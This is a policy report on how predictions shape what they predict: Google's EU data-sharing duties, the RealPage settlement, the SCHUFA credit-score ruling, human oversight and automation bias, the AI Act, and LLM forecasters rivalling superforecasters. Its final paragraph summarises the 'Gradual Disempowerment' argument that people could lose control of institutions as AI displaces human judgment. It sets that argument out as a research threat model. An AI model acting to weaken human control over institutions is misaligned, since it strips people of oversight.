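The European Union's Digital Markets Act also requires Google to share search data. Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, but it attracted few buyers. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) explains why. To protect privacy, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had entered exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed more than 90 percent of distinct queries, including almost all the rare ones. The data were also four and a half months old on average when buyers received them, so they were of little use for recent topics.

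On July 16, 2026, the Commission ordered Google to share more data with rivals, including AI chatbots as well as search engines. Google must provide daily records with more precise locations, for up to five years, at a price based on its cost of sharing them. Google has asked an EU court to suspend the order, citing privacy risks, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

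A query that only a few people enter is more likely to identify them, since it may contain a name, an address or an unusual illness. Such queries are also the most useful to a small search engine, which has the least data about them. A strict privacy filter therefore removes much of the benefit of sharing, but a loose one exposes people who never agreed to share their searches with Google's rivals. The Commission's answer is to release more of the data and control its use through contracts and audits.

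### Sharing data or restricting it

The US government also tried to limit the data a predictor can use in a case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, who decide whether to accept them. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that the software used private data from competing landlords and helped them coordinate to keep rents high.

Under a settlement the department announced in November 2025, the software may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned prices between competing landlords.

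These restrictions can reduce RealPage's influence even if every landlord keeps following its advice. The alleged harm came from recommendations that reflected what other landlords were privately charging, and without that information the software is less able to coordinate landlords. But the restrictions don't make landlords more skeptical. If most landlords in a city used the same software and accepted its recommendations, their rents could still move together even if the software used only public data. The required changes to the software's features address this more directly than the limits on data do.

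Google's power over clicks depends much less on private information about its rivals. People favor the first result even when a browser extension has put it there at random. Sharing data does not change this preference for people who stay with Google, and almost everyone stayed in Allcott and colleagues' simulation.

Sharing could still reduce Google's influence if it gave users an alternative they would use. In a simple model, Hardt and colleagues show that two companies offering perfect substitutes can be enough to reduce performative power to zero, because nobody has to put up with a change they dislike. More data might make Bing a closer substitute for Google. But many people underrate Bing until they have used it, so regulators would probably also have to change the defaults.

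Data sharing could extend Google's influence to its rivals. Google's click records partly reflect which results Google chose to put first, and a competitor that trained on them without correcting for this would copy some of those choices. With syndication, the competitor copies them directly by showing Google's own results. A website that Google ranks low could then rank low on other search engines too, even if Google lost market share.

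A competitor can correct for some of this if it knows where each result appeared on the page, and Google's original European dataset included average rank. But the competitor can't learn from those records how people would have responded to an order that Google never displayed. To find out, it would have to shuffle some of its own results, as the browser extension did, and give some of its users slightly worse rankings.

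## Credit scores and human sign-off: when a prediction counts as the decision

A loan applicant can't ignore a credit score the way someone searching Google can scroll past the first result, because the bank reads the score and makes the decision. In Germany, many of these scores come from SCHUFA, a private company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. It groups each person with others who share certain characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as they did. SCHUFA sends the resulting probability to its business partners but doesn't grant or refuse loans itself.

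A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its partners made the decisions.

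This argument uses the containment assumption as a legal defense, treating whatever happens to the applicant as the bank's doing. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself count as a decision.

### The SCHUFA ruling

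The question matters because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The Court treats this as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

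In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered each condition of Article 22 of the GDPR in turn. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. To assess the effect on the applicant, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score is too low. It therefore held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

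The Court applied the "solely automated" test to the credit score rather than the loan refusal, so a bank employee's involvement made no difference to SCHUFA's duties. If the Court had applied it to the refusal, an employee who glanced at the score and pressed a button might have taken the whole process outside Article 22.

The court also had a practical reason for treating the score as a decision. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it. The bank might have to, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so an applicant with a right to an explanation could be unable to get one.

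National Law Review describes the ruling as a rejection of SCHUFA's view that any harm comes from the independent decisions of whoever uses the score. The Court did not deny that banks are free to ignore SCHUFA's scores, but it found that they hardly ever ignored a low one.

According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, the score becomes a decision because of a finding of fact about banks. Suppose two banks buy the same score. The first refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below the cut-off, while the second asks for pay slips and refuses 60. The score is probably a decision about the first bank's applicants and perhaps not about the second's, although SCHUFA ran the same calculation for both. SCHUFA couldn't tell from its model alone whether it was producing a decision. It would need to know how its customers react, just as Simon's election forecaster in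 1954 needed to know how voters would react. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and its judgment contains no figures on refusals.

The ruling didn't outlaw credit scores. German law has a provision on scoring that might serve as the legal authorization Article 22 requires, but the Wiesbaden judges doubted that it does, because the provision regulates how a score is used and not how it is calculated. The CJEU left that question to them. If an authorizing law exists, it must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

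None of this requires a bank to disagree with a score, but a bank that never does gets no repayment data on applicants below the cut-off. Suppose 200 applicants fall below it and the bank lends to only 4 of them. The score predicts that 60 percent of this group would repay, but the true figure is 70 percent. With 4 loans, chance alone typically moves the observed repayment rate by more than 20 points, so the bank could not reliably detect a 10-point error. With 100 loans, chance typically moves the rate by less than 5 points, and the bank would probably notice the error. An applicant who successfully challenges a rejection adds only one loan to the bank's data.

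### What applicants can find out

A second case concerned the explanation owed to a customer. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and another court then had to work out what information that required in practice.

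According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It could help to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access. A country can't make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from that right.

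This would have helped OQ, who thought some of SCHUFA's entries about her were false. It does less for someone whose record is accurate but was made worse by an earlier score. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who warned that credit scores can end up "creating the financial distress they claim merely to indicate". If someone misses a payment because a low score made their loans more expensive, an accurate explanation of their next score will include the missed payment but not the first score's role in causing it.

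Such explanations also change applicants' behavior. Suppose a company tells refused applicants that they would have passed with one fewer credit card. Some will cancel a card, which raises their scores without changing their ability to repay. The number of cards then becomes a worse predictor of repayment for the next model.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which lobbies in Brussels for Austrian workers, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. By March 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states had dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. A later note from the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, offered a compromise that keeps the prohibition and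 its limited exemptions but clarifies the exemption for contracts (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026).

In the May version of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a recital (an explanatory passage before the binding articles) clarifies that a company may treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive. A lender could then automate its refusals without showing that loan officers couldn't make those decisions. Applicants would keep the right to ask for a human review afterwards, so the quality of that review would matter more.

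The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). For now, Article 22 remains as it was when the Court ruled.

### How often people overrule the machine

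Lenders can respond to the SCHUFA ruling by having a person actually consider each case before deciding on the loan, so that the score no longer determines the outcome. Other institutions have relied on this kind of human check for years, and there is some evidence about how it works.

In 2014 the Polish government introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using registration data and answers from an interview. The profile determined what help a person could get from the job center. The clerk who conducted the interview could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks did so in 0.58 percent of cases. Critics said that clerks had little time, worried about justifying a change to their supervisors, and tended to assume the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the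 system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned the system in 2019.

The 0.58 percent figure, often cited as proof of rubber-stamping, can't prove it unless we also know how often the profiles were wrong. If they were wrong in about one case in 170, the clerks might have caught every mistake. If they were wrong in one case in ten, the clerks caught at most 6 percent of the mistakes. The figure might also understate disagreement, since a clerk who disagreed with a profile could have altered the interview answers instead of formally changing the result.

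What matters is whether people disagree more when the score is wrong. Take 1,000 cases in which the score is wrong 100 times:

| Overseer | Wrong scores overruled | Correct scores overruled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never disagrees | 6 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 94 |
| Disagrees at random in a fifth of cases | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 260 |
| Disagrees mainly when the score is wrong | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 85 |

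The third overseer corrects ten times as many wrong scores as the first but also overrides 45 correct ones, so the third makes only slightly fewer errors overall. The third overseer's decisions also go against the score in 105 cases, compared with 6 for the first. Like the records of patients whom doctors treat despite a poor forecast, these cases could give the next model information that isn't already built into it. A manager who counted only errors would miss this benefit and might conclude that careful review wasn't worth the salary.

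Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task. Those with it missed events that the computer failed to point out, and they sometimes followed its advice even though it contradicted their training and instruments that were always right. The participants weren't professional pilots and the task wasn't lending, so the experiment doesn't show how often a loan officer would make the same mistakes. It does show that people with a good predictor can do worse at a task than people working alone.

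King and Mertens list reasons why people treat a prediction as credible. The predictor may have a good reputation, or the situation may require deference. Sometimes other people are already relying on the prediction, or it's the only one available. Often the procedure includes a step that uses it. Few of these reasons have much to do with evidence for the prediction. A Polish job center had to assign a profile before it could offer help, so the clerks had to use the system whatever they thought of its accuracy.

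*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, reviews 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made without any human, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require that the human contribution be meaningful. Green concluded that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight these policies assign them. The policies can also make a faulty system look acceptable, because an official has signed off on it and can take the blame if something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm and show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and that the public then get a chance to review the plan.

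### The screeners in Pennsylvania

The strongest evidence against that pessimism comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline one.

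For a time the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. This accident created a test that would be hard to justify running on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where disagreeing required a supervisor's approval.

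The Polish figure lacks this comparison. The screeners resembled the third overseer in the table more than the first, at least in the direction of their disagreements. They had heard the caller's account, which the tool hadn't used, and they could look at the family's records. If the score was low but the file showed a long history with the county, they could see that the two didn't match.

An important limit of the study is that an input error makes a score disagree with the screener's file, while an error that comes from the loop does not. The tool predicted, among other outcomes, whether the county would remove the child from home within two years, which depends partly on whether the county investigates. If years of heavier investigation have led to more removals in one neighborhood, a high score there will match the records, and a screener who checks it against the file will find no reason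 to object.

The county's experience also shows why access to other information isn't enough by itself. The Polish clerks interviewed unemployed people in person, so they too had information that the computer lacked. But they reportedly didn't have time to consider it and feared the consequences of acting on it.

The pressure can be far greater in war. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site *Local Call* reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000. Intelligence officers told the reporters that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mostly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. The military denied using AI to identify militants or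 to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts contradict each other about what the system does and differ on how carefully people checked the targets, but in both, a person approved the target.

### What makes an overseer independent

Even a rational overseer will usually defer to a good predictor. Suppose a score correctly predicts whether someone will repay 90 percent of the time, a loan officer reading the same file is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the score is right 69 percent of the time. If the score's accuracy rises to 99 percent, it is right in 96 percent of disagreements. An officer who wants to be accurate and has no information beyond the file should follow the score in both cases. Training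 people to resist automation bias wouldn't change this, because deferring is the rational choice here. The third premise of the containment assumption therefore weakens as predictions improve, since the officer remains free to ignore the score but has less reason to.

So an overseer needs information that the predictor doesn't have. In the first bank example, the officer called the applicant's employer. A letter about a new job can justify overruling even a very accurate score, because the score was right on average for people without such a letter. The information also has to be independent of earlier predictions. If other banks consulted SCHUFA to set the interest rates on the applicant's other loans, an officer who checks those loans for a second opinion is partly seeing SCHUFA's prediction again.

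An officer needs time to use the information, and two minutes per file isn't enough. Time is also the resource most likely to shrink as the predictor succeeds, because employers usually buy such systems to process more cases with the same staff.

Authority and blame are harder to see from outside. A loan officer who lends against the score has to explain any loss, but never finds out when a borrower refused because of the score would have repaid. Even without a formal penalty for disagreeing, officers learn that following the score is safer. Allegheny County's rule on supervisors also discourages disagreement somewhat, but its screeners still disagreed, so this kind of pressure doesn't always stop people from overriding a score. A bank could reduce the imbalance by reviewing a random sample of refusals as seriously as it reviews defaults.

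An institution can also measure how independently its officers judge. It could ask them to record a judgment before they see the score, then track how often they abandon that judgment and whether they were right to. Or it could plant a few wrong scores, like the accidental ones in Pennsylvania, and correct them before they affect anyone. Airports already test security staff this way by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Planted errors have the same weakness as the Pennsylvania study, because the easiest mistakes to plant are those that conflict with the file.

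### The AI Act on oversight and feedback

The EU's AI Act tries to deal with both overseers and feedback. It treats scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many uses of AI in hiring, public benefits and policing. It exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not if they profile people, so SCHUFA's defense would fail under the Act too.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers who have the necessary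 competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Article 15(4) applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and take measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

Companies don't have to comply with these rules yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but technical standards and guidance were late. The text described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* moved the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert dates the provisional deal between Parliament and the Council to May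 7, 2026. The amendment came into force in July.

Even when the rules apply, they don't cover several of these loops. Article 14 requires that people be able to overrule a system, but it doesn't set a minimum for how often they catch its mistakes or require anyone to measure this. The Polish system might well have passed, since its clerks could change any profile. Being aware of automation bias wouldn't have given the clerks more time. Article 26 doesn't explicitly forbid penalizing overseers who disagree with the system, though a regulator might read such a rule into the duty to support them.

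Article 15(4) is worded to cover systems that keep learning after release, but fixed models can create the same feedback loop. A bank could buy a fixed model and replace it every January with one trained on the latest records. The loop would be slower, and it's at best unclear whether the article would apply. There would be a similar gap for the hospital in the simulation, where one system's kidney alarms spoiled the training data for a later model for predicting death and degraded that model.

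The reference to biased outputs raises a different problem. In the earlier loan example, the retrained model made weak applicants less likely to repay, but its forecasts matched what happened. An auditor looking for bias in the usual sense, a gap between forecast and outcome, would find none.

The Act also excludes AI for military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to a system like Lavender even if an EU country used one. Promises between governments are less specific. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included the agreement. Bessent's description left out how much time the humans would have and what else they would know, so a 20-second check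 of a target would count as involvement.

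## Language models as forecasters: accuracy, deference and use in 2026

Users can ask a forecaster built on a language model almost any question about the future that they can state precisely, and they get back a probability with reasons. This is close to what the early writers on oracles had in mind. A credit score predicts one thing about millions of people, but these forecasters cover so many subjects that their overseers could be investors, ministers or people reading the news.

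In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a 7 percent chance, listing 212 sources. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8 percent, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. The agreement is reassuring, but all three forecasts could be wrong, and nobody can check them until 2040.

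### How the systems work

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. The system gives the question to ten copies of a language model. Each copy searches the news, decides what to look for next, and produces a probability and a written argument. The ten forecasts often differ, because one copy has missed an important article or started from the wrong base rate (how often such events usually happen). A supervisor model then lists the disagreements and runs its own searches to settle them. If the supervisor assigns high confidence to its corrected probability, the system uses it. Otherwise, the system averages the ten forecasts.

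The supervisor's extra searches are essential. When a model only read and combined the ten forecasts, the result was worse than their plain average because the model gave outliers too much weight.

The last step corrects for hedging. Language models tend to give answers too close to 50 percent, probably because of how developers train them on human feedback. The system therefore stretches each forecast p into a bolder one, p′:

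log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p))

A forecast of 50 percent stays where it is, 70 percent becomes 81, and 30 percent becomes 19.

Researchers usually grade these systems by the Brier score, the average squared error used in the bank-run examples. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. On a standard set of 498 questions, a single run scored about 0.118, the average of ten runs 0.114 and the full system 0.108.

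These systems need recent news to forecast well. On 64 prediction-market questions that closed in August 2025, Bridgewater's system scored 0.100 with search, where lower is better. Without search it scored 0.361, worse than answering 50 percent every time. The news it finds can include the effects of its own earlier forecasts.

### Parity with the best human forecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political predictions, and found that they were little more accurate than chance. He later identified a small group of people who did much better, and called them superforecasters. They are now the usual human benchmark for AI forecasts.

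The main comparison is ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Half of the test's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the superforecasters were ahead by 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress for the models, and projected parity for November.

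It came sooner, in July, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the best of them, from the company Cassi AI, and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values mean that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show that the systems are equally accurate. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

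Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores from ForecastBench, which converts Brier scores into an index on which perfect foresight scores 100 and constant answers of 50 percent score 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI systems 68.8, both far from perfect. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 percent chance to each of a series of events that all then happened. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61.

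Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024. The superforecasters answered one set of questions that month, working largely alone, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters are more accurate when they work in teams and keep updating their forecasts, as they normally do. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI, but its complaint about the old baseline is fair. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026.

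The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by giving professionals and bots the same questions at the same time. In the results reported by Metaculus for spring 2026 and by Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of the ten best bots scored as follows against ten professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
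| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is far too small to show that the professionals were better forecasters (p = 0.935). But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points. Someone who picks an AI forecaster without checking its record may get a much worse one than these headline results suggest.

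### Copying the market

*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Events that the platforms gave a p percent chance happened about p percent of the time. Forecasters will therefore struggle to beat a market price, though they can easily copy it.

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see a recent market price before they answer, as the superforecasters did. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and asks whether the top systems are forecasting or just repeating the market.

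*The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, tested 527 entries. On market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This comparison is a little harsh, because the benchmark grades forecasts against a price ten days newer than the one it shows. Even so, three-quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who copied the older price. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the index without a price and 68.1 with one. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to the price made the forecasts worse on balance.

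*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It finds that two years of larger models did not change this result, but that superforecasters did add information beyond the market price in the one round with human data.

Bridgewater's results suggest the opposite. Alur and colleagues kept their system from seeing prices and tested it on 1,610 questions from busy markets. It scored 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111 (lower is better). But a weighted average, about one-third AI forecast and two-thirds market price, scored 0.106, better than either alone. A forecast can be less accurate than the price and still contain information that the price doesn't reflect. As the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains, a weak forecaster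 whose errors are unrelated to the group's can help more than a strong one who repeats what the group already knows. Both findings may be right, since the earlier one concerns general models and Bridgewater's concerns a specialized system with good search.

The dispute matters for influence as well as accuracy. The Financial Times tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions and, according to Good Judgment, found that its forecasts matched the market's. The system's explanation of one forecast included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". If traders began to follow such systems, the AI's inputs would include prices that its own forecasts had helped to set. The market would then be a poor check on the AI, just as the interest rates on an applicant's other loans are a poor check on a credit score that lenders used to set them.

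### Five rounds with a fake predictor

People may also change their behavior because they believe an AI has predicted it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four online studies with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about rational choice.

Participants see two boxes and can take both or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the person will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The contents are fixed before the choice, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may expect $3 for taking only Box B and $1 for taking both, and so give up the guaranteed $1. None of the studies used a working predictor.

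In the first study, 41 percent of people took only Box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 percent when they thought a random wheel had set the contents. The difference was larger in the second study, which had 601 participants: 45 percent for the AI and 15 percent for a random generator. Letting people chat with the AI first made no significant difference (42 percent took only Box B). Across the two studies, believing that an AI had made a prediction roughly tripled the odds of giving up the dollar. A person who gives it up gets nothing instead of $1 if Box B is empty, and $3 instead of $4 if it is full.

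The third study replaced the boxes with imagined situations, including a job interview and a coupon for mobile data. People made the equivalent choice in 11 percent of cases without a prediction, 27 percent with an AI's prediction and 37 percent with a human expert's. So the effect isn't specific to AI, and in this study it was larger with human experts. In the first two studies, people who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, so the effect didn't come from ignorance about the technology.

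The fourth study most closely resembles the loop in this report. Its 201 participants played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. The "AI" always predicted that half of them would take only Box B and that the others would take both boxes. The overall accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent because participants adapted to them.

This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, as Naito and Shirado call it, but faith in AI may not be the cause. The improvement came from the group for whom the AI always predicted both boxes. In that group Box B was always empty, so anyone who took only Box B got nothing. People could learn from their winnings to take both boxes, and by the last round about 69 percent did. In the other group, where Box B was always full, people didn't move toward the prediction. The experiment shows that a prediction can become more accurate if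 it determines people's payoffs, as a credit score does when it sets an interest rate.

Faith may also explain why 31 percent of people in the first group were still choosing Box B alone after five rounds in which it was empty. That was twice the share in the random condition of the earlier study.

Participants' trust didn't grow as the AI became more accurate. On average they thought it was right about 58 percent of the time, and this estimate stayed flat over the five rounds. Naito and Shirado suggest that an outsider who saw only the rising accuracy might well have been more impressed, but the study didn't test outsiders.

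### Forecasting with a model's help

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people six questions about the future and gave each an AI assistant. One version had instructions to reason like a superforecaster, and another had instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had a weaker model that offered no forecasts. People with either of the stronger assistants were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than the control group. After dropping one question that produced extreme answers, the researchers found a gain of 41 percent with the superforecaster assistant and 29 percent with the overconfident one.

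An assistant designed to give bad advice was surprisingly helpful. People may have ignored its forecasts and used its facts, or a capable model may be useful even with poor instructions. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In either case, a user would notice better results and have no obvious reason to suspect the advice.

A smaller study looked at how people used the models. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had people in Berkeley forecast live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Ming sorted those with an AI model into groups afterward, according to how they had worked with it. The errors here are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so constant answers of 50 percent would score 25:

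| Forecaster | People | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Person who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Person who used the model to check an earlier guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Person who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

More than half of the people with a model mostly deferred to it. They did better than people working alone but worse than the models. Those who checked their own guesses against the model did worst of all, apparently because they used it to confirm what they already thought. This counts against having loan officers record a judgment before they see a score, although nine people are too few to settle it and the officers wouldn't be looking for confirmation. The nine who argued with the model beat every model in the study. They scored higher than the others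 on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well with any tool.

Ming also tried a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. The share of people who reasoned with it rose from 21 to 30 percent. But those who would otherwise have copied the AI's answers did no better than people without AI, and users rated the model 1 or 2 out of 10. A company that offered such a model to get its customers to think for themselves might lose many of them.

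Consulting the same model can also make a crowd's average forecast less accurate, because averaging works when people's errors differ and partly cancel out. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd less so. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect on crowds and found no consistent sign of it.

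The same paper describes a bakery that used AI to forecast the next day's sales. Forecasts became more accurate and the bakery threw away less, but it also sold less, possibly because it baked less. If a bakery makes only what the forecast calls for and runs out at three o'clock, its sales records will match the forecast but leave out the customers who came later.

### Traders, firms and governments

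Traders can profit from accurate forecasts, and they report some of the most striking results. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another said theirs was beating the stock market by 25 percent. Alexander believed them, but he had met them around a prediction-market conference, and people whose bots had lost money had less reason to talk.

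The first founder didn't expect to repeat the success, because the AI had already made the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were arriving. Each successful bet moves the price toward the forecast, which reduces the pricing error that made the bet profitable. Alur and colleagues likewise note that widely available AI forecasters may make later predictions in financial markets harder.

Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared earnings forecasts from the start-up Samaya with those of Wall Street analysts, and Samaya's were more accurate in 40 of 50 cases. Executives try to meet the analysts' forecasts, because a chief executive's job can depend on it. If investors began to judge companies by the AI's forecasts instead, executives would have a reason to aim for those.

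Evidence of use outside finance is thinner. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and support their analysis. The Astral Codex Ten essay speculates about a future in which defense analysts and political consultants cite AI forecasts. The Czech National Bank does use machine forecasts. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), its model predicted quarterly growth with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists. The bank's machine-learning model uses weekly data, and EconoTimes doesn't describe it as a language model. Its accuracy also doesn't show whether it has changed any decision on interest rates.

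It's also unclear whether good results have brought AI forecasters more data. Most of what they read is public, so a successful system doesn't automatically get information its rivals lack, whereas Google gets such information from its users' clicks. Private records could change that. Lightning Rod, which sells forecasting models, offers to run them on clients' own data, but the offer alone doesn't show how many clients have accepted or whether a track record persuaded them. A bank that had opened its files to a forecaster would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence either way.

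A forecaster's authority is just as hard to measure. Useful evidence would include how often clients act against the forecasts and whether that rate changes as the forecasts improve. Poland's job centers produced at least the first figure, but no comparable data seems to be public for AI forecasters.

### Losing control or gaining it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI trying to take it. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and citizens. As AI does more of the work, they need people less. Institutions that keep slower human judgment fall behind competitors that drop it, so even managers who prefer human judgment come under pressure to give it up. Losing control in one area then makes it harder to keep control in others, for example if companies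 that rely on AI use their profits to influence the law.

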